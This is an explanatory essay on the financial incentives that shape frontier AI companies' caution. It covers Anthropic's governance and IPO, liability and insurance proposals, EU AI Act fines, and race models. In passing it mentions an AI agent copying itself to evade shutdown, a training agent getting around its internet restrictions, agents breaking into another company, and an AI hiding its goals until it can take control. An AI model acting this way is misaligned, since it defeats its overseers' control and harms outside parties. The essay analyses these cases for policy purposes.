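Protos writes that nobody will be able to outvote the co-founders. This is true of ordinary shareholder votes, but the trust still controls a majority of the board. If the co-founders wanted to release a dangerous model, the trust could appoint four directors who would vote to delay it or replace the chief executive. This would take time, and the trust would have to learn about the danger before the release.

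The co-founders could respond by trying to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this takes the agreement of all seven and a majority vote among voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces to do this in a dispute over whether to delay a model. thezvi reads the prospectus similarly. But a single co-founder who sided with the trust could block the move.

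Even if the trust survives, it may not be well suited to this job. thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, although Anthropic intends the trustees to include people with expertise in AI safety. Anthropic's board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both the trust and the committee have some power, but they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to judge whether a model was safe.

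These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from investors who want more caution as well as from those who want faster profits. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's warning that the arrangements make it harder for outsiders to force a merger or remove directors. In the earlier examples, the holder with $100,000 of shares and the fund that owns part of everything both had reason to oppose the risky release, but neither could win a vote at Anthropic.

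The people who do have power would gain far more from a rising share price. Each co-founder owns more than $20 billion of shares, so a release that added 5% to the company's value would make each of them at least $1 billion richer, as in the last row of the first table. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce each one's personal gain to about $200 million. The employees, who might join them in a vote against the trust, hold an estimated $232 billion of shares. They may not base their decisions on money, and the co-founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough. But the structure depends on their continuing to care about safety even when they would profit from neglecting it.

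Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not give in to business pressure. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. The two are compatible if Anthropic would hold back a model that failed its safety tests but otherwise develop new ones as fast as its rivals do. Amodei's promise would then be only as reliable as the tests, and Anthropic warns that they may become less reliable.

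More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Coxon was among them. The protesters would bear the risk as much as any shareholder, but they had no way to express their objection through the market, and the shares closed up 17%.

### Why OpenAI didn't list in 2026

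OpenAI filed confidential listing documents in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety and alignment. *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express) quotes more of the same interview, in which he said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

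His decision suggests that he expected public shareholders to make caution harder. OpenAI had hinted at this in June, when it said it wanted to do some things that are probably easier for a private company. A private company doesn't have a share price that can fall within minutes after it announces a delay. Tallarita says of Anthropic that when a decision is good for safety but bad for profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company.

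But OpenAI also had little need for the money. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, and that it would be a public company in 2027, or earlier if business kept improving. A company with the same worries and less cash might have had to list anyway. Staying private also doesn't remove all the pressure, because private investors want a return too.

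## Can liability and insurance make companies pay for catastrophic risk?

Shareholders have little financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Tort law, which lets people sue whoever injures them, can make the company pay. If the company expects its new model to do $60 million of damage to other people, and expects to pay for all of it, the damage becomes a cost of releasing the model, like electricity or salaries, rather than an externality.

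How well liability works depends partly on what victims have to prove. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to activities classed as abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way.

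Suppose the model would earn $50 million before any damages. An extra safety measure would cost $10 million and cut the expected harm from $60 million to $20 million.

| The company's choice | Expected harm to outsiders | Expected profit under negligence | Expected profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the measure | $60 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| Release with the measure | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
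| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict liability, the company does best by taking the measure. In the negligence column, we assume that no other company takes it, so the court doesn't find the company negligent for leaving it out. In theory the court should, because spending $10 million on the measure would prevent $40 million of harm. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that courts in practice mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If the whole industry neglects a precaution, neglecting it can count as reasonable.

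Even with an ideal court, negligence liability would fail to deter some harmful releases. If the model earned only $25 million, a company that took the measure would make $15 million and leave outsiders with $20 million of harm. It would owe them nothing, since it had taken reasonable care. Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current American law doesn't treat a decision not to build or deploy an AI as a reasonable precaution. Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm, turning its $15 million profit into a $5 million loss, so it would hold the model back.

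### When the harm is larger than the company

The company in the first section did better by skipping extra tests because it couldn't lose more than it was worth, and the same limit applies to damages. Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion (1% of its assets), so it has reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth to society.

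Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked whether frontier companies could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that commercial insurers might cover. In 2025 he thought Google and Microsoft easily could, but many startups, probably including Anthropic, could not. Anthropic has since accumulated many times that amount.

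He concludes that competition and overconfident founders distort decisions more than a lack of assets does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. His conclusion is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but the lack of assets is a severe problem again for a $10 trillion one.

Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing in Lawfare, proposes shared residual liability, which would make the other frontier companies pay what the responsible one can't. If five companies had $1 trillion each, victims could recover $5 trillion of $10 trillion in damages, and each company would have a reason to watch the other four. When a reader suggested dividing liability between a company, its programmers and the system's operator, Weil replied that this would multiply the amount victims could recover by less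 than ten. None of these arrangements helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

### Charging companies for near misses

Weil proposes to collect the money before the catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto other companies' computers to avoid being shut down, and does $50 million of damage before its developer stops it. Ordinary damages would be $50 million. But the accident also reveals a flaw that might have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would let the court add punitive damages for that potential disaster, on top of this compensation.

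*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states the goal, which is that companies should expect to pay about as much in damages as the harm they expect to cause. In a simplified form, this means

punitive damages = expected harm the company would never pay for ÷ chance of a near miss that ends in court.

The company with $1 trillion leaves $90 billion of expected harm unpaid. If it has a 20% chance of a near miss, the punitive damages should be $450 billion, because 20% of $450 billion is $90 billion.

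To calculate this sum, a court would need to know how likely the catastrophe was, how bad it would have been and how likely the near miss was. Weil would have juries rely on expert testimony and choose an estimate that a reasonable person could have reached. Reasonable estimates may vary enormously. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is $800 billion. Regulators who decide how much testing to require face the same uncertainty, but they don't have to convert it into a single dollar amount.

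The proposal also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, the punitive damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the company has. It can pay the full amount only if the chance is at least 9%, nine times the chance of the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his framework wouldn't work very well if companies expect few warning shots. An AI that hid its goals until it was strong enough to take control might not produce any.

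A company could even profit by making near misses rarer without making catastrophe less likely. Suppose it trains its model to avoid visible accidents, which cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 2% but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Since it can't pay more than $1 trillion, its expected punitive damages fall from $90 billion to $20 billion. Weil recognises this danger and wants the award to depend heavily on how much the precautions that would have prevented the near miss would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The court would then have a fourth thing to estimate.

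American law currently allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He sees no way for courts to relax these rules for AI alone. The US Supreme Court also wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and $450 billion in punitive damages would be 9,000 times the $50 million in compensation. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. A legislature could also announce the rule in advance, whereas courts have to wait for cases, which might take too long if AI improves very quickly.

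Trout prefers that the government charge AI companies a premium for the risks that private insurers can't cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either, so for that risk the premium would really be a tax. Its advantage over punitive damages is that companies would pay it even if there had been no near miss. The government would still have to estimate the risk.

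### Can insurers act as regulators?

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company could then train or release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford. The insurer should be more cautious than the company, because it pays for accidents and doesn't share in the profits.

Suppose a policy pays up to $2 billion and the insurer sees a 3% chance each year of paying the full amount. The insurer has to charge at least $60 million a year. If better isolation of test systems reduced the chance to 1%, it could charge $20 million, so the company would have reason to spend up to $40 million a year on isolation. But if the insurer charged the same price either way, the company would have less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers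 can limit it by inspecting their customers or refusing to cover careless ones. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in.

Companies with few assets won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. A company with $500 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage expects to pay only $5 million without insurance, while full cover would cost at least $20 million.

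Policy limits create the same kind of gap as limited assets. An insurer with a $2 billion limit pays no more for a $10 trillion disaster than for a $2 billion one. If the larger disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the insurer's expected payout is $20 million, while the expected harm is $100 billion. The insurer has good reason to prevent accidents but none to keep a $2 billion accident from becoming a far larger one. Trout argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also help prevent existential ones, to the extent that the two risks are related. Weil's proposal relies on a similar connection.

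### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging example of private insurers pricing a rare disaster. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability, required them to carry insurance and promised government support for larger losses. Insurers pooled their money and formed what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier.

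Trout reports that the pool has judged risk well. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. When regulators reviewed actual accidents in 1992, the insurers' estimate proved more accurate.

The cap is less encouraging. It lets victims collect quickly, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that it doesn't limit the harm an accident can do. The American cap is now roughly $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2023 that the Fukushima accident would cost 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion. After an accident on that scale in the United States, victims or taxpayers would bear about nine-tenths of the cost.

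*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends the nuclear model for AI, with strict liability for the developer alone, capped well above what the developer could pay itself. But AI is probably harder to insure than reactors, since a reactor runs for decades while AI companies release new models every few months. Insurers also price unforeseen dangers badly. Before 11 September 2001, they included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion.

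Trout would require the few leading AI developers to buy at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. He would bar them from using their own insurance subsidiaries and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have reason to share safety research and put pressure on careless members.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and doubts that the existing market would supply much more than $500 million. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it earned that much in little more than a day. The premium would hardly slow such a company, though an insurer could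 stop it by refusing to cover a model.

### What AI companies can buy today

In late 2025, Trout found that existing policies probably covered most ordinary AI failures, such as false information and copyright violations. Nearly all excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are some of the ways an AI catastrophe might happen. Some insurers had also begun to exclude AI more broadly. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, insurers were drafting broad AI exclusions and selling separate AI policies, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Cyber insurance developed the same way.

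The amounts insured are small for companies of this size. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing an October 2025 Financial Times report, says OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic was then using its own money to help pay a single $1.5 billion settlement. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money for future claims, which would help it pay victims but would not give an outside insurer any say over its safety practices.

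Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not cover all the liability from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour. CBS News quotes its warning that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The company might also be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

### How large are Europe's fines?

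A regulator can punish a company for taking a risk even if nobody has been hurt. Partly for this reason, some legal scholars think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the problem that AI companies don't bear the costs they impose on others.

The European Union has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

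The law bases the ceiling on turnover from the previous financial year, so the ceiling is low for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The second row below assumes that Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches its third-quarter revenue.

| Year of the fine | Previous year's revenue | Maximum fine |
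|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.6 billion | $138 million |
| 2027 | About $50 billion | About $1.5 billion |

Suppose Anthropic could raise its sales by 10% for three months by releasing a model early. At its third-quarter sales rate, that would bring in about $1.7 billion. If half of this were profit, the company would gain about $840 million, so a fine wouldn't deter it in 2026 even if it were sure to receive one. In 2027 the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of receiving it were above 56%.

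An order to withdraw a model could cost far more. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its provider. If a fifth of Anthropic's sales were in the EU, losing them for three months would cost it $3.4 billion in revenue, more than twice the 2027 ceiling. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

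The Commission may also be reluctant to use its powers against American companies. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Researchers and campaigners have urged the Commission to act early anyway, and one predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

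The Commission appears not to have fined any provider of general-purpose AI by early December 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some of them to developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler was still advising companies on how to handle these requests on 2 December, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests come before formal proceedings, so the absence of a fine after four months is weak evidence about whether the Commission will eventually impose one.

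## Why companies that prefer caution may still race

Fines and damages raise a company's expected loss from a disaster. But a company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance to lead the market, and it can still suffer from its rivals' accidents. A game between two companies, using only illustrative numbers, shows how large the expected loss must be before both are careful.

The companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can race or be careful. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each company loses a further L.

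| | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to a company that races | Payoff to a careful company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 2% | – | 49 − 0.02L |
| One races | 8% | 73.6 − 0.08L | 18.4 − 0.08L |
| Both race | 15% | 42.5 − 0.15L | – |

For example, a lone racer has a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe and an 80% chance of then winning 100, for an expected gain of 73.6. It also has an 8% chance of losing L.

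Suppose L is 200. If its rival is careful, a company gets 57.6 by racing and 45 by being careful. If its rival races, it gets 12.5 by racing and 2.4 by being careful. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 12.5 each. This is a coordination failure, because they would get 45 each if both were careful.

Racing is the better choice against a careful rival if 73.6 − 0.08L is more than 49 − 0.02L, which is true when L is below 410. It is the better choice against a racing rival if 42.5 − 0.15L is more than 18.4 − 0.08L, which is true when L is below about 344. Both companies therefore race if L is below about 344, and both are careful if it is above 410.

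Between those values, each company wants to do the opposite of the other. If L is 380, a company with a careful rival gets 43.2 by racing and 41.4 by being careful. If the rival races, the company gets −14.5 by racing and −12 by being careful. Each company would therefore like to convince the other that it will race no matter what, so that the other gives way. If both commit to racing, they get the worst outcome in the game.

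L depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the prize is $1 trillion, so one unit in the game is $10 billion. A company that counted only its existing business, worth another $1 trillion, would have an L of 100 and would race. If it counted every human life, at $10 million each, L would be 8 million. Owners count very little of that loss because almost all of it falls on other people.

Companies would also be more careful if racing gave them less of an advantage. If a lone racer won only 55% of the time instead of 80%, both companies would be careful even with L at 100. Customers could reduce the advantage by preferring reliable products to early ones. Competition would then make AI safer, but only in ways that customers want and can check.

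### Why more rivals can make a race more dangerous

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race to build AI with any number of teams. Chance determines each team's skill, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

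The choice also depends on enmity, the model's term for how much teams dislike losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's skill, enmity is 1, and the most skilled team is 0.1 ahead of the next. The second team would rather give up all its precautions than lose, so the leader can keep a safety level of only about 0.1 and still win, which means a 90% chance of disaster. More generally, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If enmity were 0.2, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.5.

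Extra teams raise the danger because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the second-best is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With enmity at 1, the average chances of disaster are as follows:

| Number of teams | No team knows anyone's skill, including its own | Every team knows everyone's skill |
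|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A team that doesn't know any team's skill, including its own, has to choose its precautions for an average race. If it learns that it has a close rival, it will give up nearly all of them. A team that learns it has a long lead can be more careful, but long leads are too rare to offset the precautions lost in close races.

The model makes the extreme assumption that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Its teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they can't slow down and see whether their rivals do the same.

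### Can rivals restrain each other?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a firm that races. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. For simplicity, the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both stay level with safety research. Racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth, so the firms won't keep to the slower pace if the risk is below 5% a year.

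Above 5%, both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but a firm can't bring this about alone. If its rival will race whatever happens, slowing down costs it 10 points of growth a year, because its own capability grows half as fast. Racing can therefore continue until the risk exceeds 10% a year. (These thresholds hold if the firms discount future profits by more than 10% a year.)

Between 5% and 10%, the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. Each wants to race if the other will always race, but will pace itself if the other does too. This differs from the middle range of the two-company game because the firms can now respond to each other, so a firm tempted to speed up has to consider that its rival may then race forever.

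The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. When rivals see a new model only after it goes on sale, a firm that speeds up can build a lead before they react. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Knowledge of rivals increases the danger in the 2016 model, but teams there can only adjust their precautions to their lead, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up. AI companies, which release new models every few months, are closer to these firms, although they can't see one another's unreleased models.

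Firms in this model hold back because they fear losing profits, and they do so only at risks that most people would consider intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to restrain if they also counted the losses to society.

A shared risk doesn't stop companies from competing for a lead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much that competition could speed up AI development. In the calculation, three companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule chosen to maximize their combined payoff, it would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

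The slower path is safer in the model mainly because safety research has more time to accumulate. A year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Companies could in principle get most of the benefit by slowing down near the end, since three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months.

Gan separates two reasons companies go too fast. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize. Removing the competition for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When the results are averaged over both orders of removal, the competition accounts for 65% of the gap. That share falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

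On these figures, making each company pay for the danger it causes would leave much of the race in place. But the figures describe a scenario, not real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half of their computing power to make AI more capable, then worked out how strong competition must be for them to choose that, so the model isn't evidence that companies race this hard.

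Gan also finds that each company races harder when there are more of them, and that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all. However, the companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because none could get ahead by rushing. Real companies that publish their work do so after a delay and keep some of it private, so racing would still give them some advantage.

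### Have companies behaved as the models predict?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the 2016 model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The joint pause Anthropic called for in June also depended on what its rivals did.

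Anthropic made the competitive argument to investors in its October prospectus. In thezvi's strong paraphrase, the company's main business plan is to build AI that builds better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In a milder sentence quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that don't adopt similar ones. Companies list risks partly for legal protection, so neither version shows how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

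In an updated version of the filing, Anthropic said it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It was considering policy changes to keep people in control of development. If thezvi's summary is right, the company believes it needs to automate its research to survive but can't yet safely automate all of it.

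Investors' expectations add to the pressure. Exame (2026) reports that banks projected Anthropic's 2028 revenue at $190 billion to $200 billion, which the company can reach only by continuing to release more capable models. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI".

Yet Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for rivals to agree. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and security, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several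 weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. It announced that it was pausing all other training, testing and use of tools with its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did poorly on alignment tests.

These decisions contradict the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. They are easier to explain if the companies had learned that racing was more dangerous than they thought. Suppose an incident convinces a company that one racer creates a 20% chance of catastrophe and two racers a 35% chance, instead of 8% and 15%. With L at 150, it would have raced at the old risks. At the new risks, if its rival is careful, it gets 46 by being careful and 34 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −14 by being careful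 and −20 by racing. It therefore slows down whatever its rival does, even though it cares no more about the public than before.

The companies also had ordinary business reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, so weak controls exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, investigations and further embarrassment. A model that exceeds its instructions can also harm paying customers. The pauses are good evidence that companies respond to visible failures, but much weaker evidence of what a company would do if its tests looked fine and the danger was still theoretical.

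Companies can also suffer from a rival's failures. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to slow down alone, because a careful company can still be hurt by a rival's accident.

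### What did the delays cost?

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said on 15 September that releasing advanced models more slowly wouldn't undermine the company's business or its revenue growth. Hürriyet Daily News quotes her as saying that "even if we stop today", the amount of intelligence already available is massive. Many customers have barely begun to use existing models, so OpenAI could keep selling those for some time.

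A short pause costs little on almost any assumption. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, or roughly $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the two-week pause delayed a model that would have raised sales by 10%, it cost about $190 million in sales, or 0.4% of a year's revenue. It may have cost less, because a company can often make up for a two-week delay before release.

The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to estimate. OpenAI's revenue fell about $1 billion short in November. The weak debut of GPT-6.2 is a more likely cause than Astra's absence, but even if Astra's absence caused the entire shortfall, the company could easily afford a few such months. Friar spoke before the shortfall, and a finance chief has good reason to reassure investors, but these figures don't prove her wrong.

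Longer delays could be much more expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. That is at least $13.4 billion of $16.8 billion. Models that anyone can download were only about four months behind the paid ones on average. The price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, or by about half every four to five months. A company that released the same model four months late might have to charge about half as much for it.

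The revenue figure overstates the cost if customers would have kept paying for an older model when no newer one was available. They might do that if every company slowed down together, but when one company pauses alone, its customers can buy a newer model from a competitor. Exame makes a similar point about open models, which could take customers from whichever company slows down first. Friar could therefore be right about an industry-wide slowdown but too optimistic about a long one by OpenAI alone.

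The pauses so far have lasted weeks, but the common rule in Gan's scenario would add more than four years. A company that can give up 0.4% of its annual revenue to fix a known problem may still be unable or unwilling to give up several generations of models.

### Do leaders race because they think it is safe?

Companies may hurry mainly because their leaders think the risk is small, rather than because of competition. In the two-company game, a company that believes each chance of catastrophe is a tenth of the original figure will race whatever its rival does if L is below about 4,200, and will always be careful only if L is above about 4,900. A company that counts the loss at 2,000 would be careful at the original risks but races at these lower ones. Making it count more of the public's losses would help less than convincing it that the danger is real.

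People in the industry disagree widely about the danger. Exame reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, sees more than a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next decade. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees "zero chance" that it will threaten humanity by 2030. Their views differ partly because they cover different periods, but someone who agreed with Huang would have no safety reason to slow down even without a competitor.

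*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an If Anyone Builds It essay by critics who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argues that game theory explains only part of the companies' behaviour. It puts more weight on optimism, familiarity with extreme risks, and the difference between accepting an argument and really expecting its conclusion. Engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will suffer serious structural failure in 50 years. Amodei, by contrast, presented his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe as a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

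The comparison shows that AI companies accept risks that other engineers wouldn't, but not why. Someone who felt trapped by competitors might accept the same risk reluctantly. The essay's claims about what executives privately feel are guesses, as it partly acknowledges.

Its argument about who starts AI companies is stronger. In 2015, people who thought that aligning a superintelligence might be very difficult were less likely to found a company to build one. The people now running AI companies may therefore be unusually optimistic even if experts as a whole are not. The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows. If each of five independent companies has a 20% chance of underestimating the danger so badly that it goes ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Even if the other four judge the risk correctly, they might be unable to stop that company.

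A leader who takes the danger seriously can also conclude that his own company should win. Suppose a company thinks its AI would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and its rival's would do so 15% of the time, regardless of how fast they go. Racing makes the company more likely to win, so by its own estimates it would lower the overall risk from 13% to 10% if the rival races, and from 10% to 7% if the rival is careful. In this case, a larger L gives the company more reason to race.

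If each company believes it is the safer one, both race and at least one of them is wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models an AI race between two players, calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap". It suggests the trap arises when players invest different amounts in safety research and so pose different risks. Higher damages or fines wouldn't necessarily stop companies from racing, since each would see winning as the best way to avoid the catastrophe.

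Anthropic is the most obvious possible example. Its founders told investors that they started it in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". They could be right that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, but their argument also depends on its presence not making those rivals go faster. In the race models, an additional competitor usually speeds up the others.

The best test of these explanations would be to see what a company does once its rivals have credibly agreed to stop. A company that was racing only because of its rivals would slow down, while one that thought the risk was small would continue. No frontier company has faced that choice. Several leaders have called for a joint slowdown, which fits the first explanation, but a company gives up little by making such a call until its rivals accept.

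Leaders' statements about their own decisions support both explanations. Elon Musk said in 2025 that worries about making "Terminator real" had slowed his work on AI until he realized that it was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that AI would most likely be good for humanity. If Anyone Builds It points out that researchers who now say China would otherwise build superintelligence first didn't give that reason when OpenAI began.

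## Can agreements and rules change what competition rewards?

Companies gain from racing because of the rules they compete under as well as the market, and governments can change the rules. In the two-company race, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 200, a company gains 12.6 by racing if its rival is careful and 10.1 if its rival also races. An expected penalty for racing of more than 12.6 would therefore make both companies careful. Each would then get 45 instead of 12.5, so both have reason to support a penalty that applies to both.

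A penalty works only if the companies also have a defined limit, so that they can tell who is racing, and a way to verify that others keep to it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 25.2. If they catch a tenth, it has to be above 126, which is more than the prize. The agreement also has to cover everyone who could overtake its members. If only one company faces the penalty, its rival still races. The careful company then gets 2.4, compared with 12.5 without the agreement, so it does better to stay out.

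### What the measures of 2026 contain

None of the measures that companies and governments adopted in 2026 has all four parts. A law that Dario Amodei proposed in November comes closest.

| Measure | Limit on pace | Way to verify it | Penalty for breach | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | None | None | None | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators, September | None | Outsiders working inside the company | Bad publicity | Anthropic and OpenAI |
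| US–China dialogue, September | None | None, only a hotline for incidents | None | Two governments |
| White House Accord, September | None | Outside auditors | None | Six American companies |
| Audit laws in Illinois and California | None | Audits | Legal penalties | Companies subject to state law |
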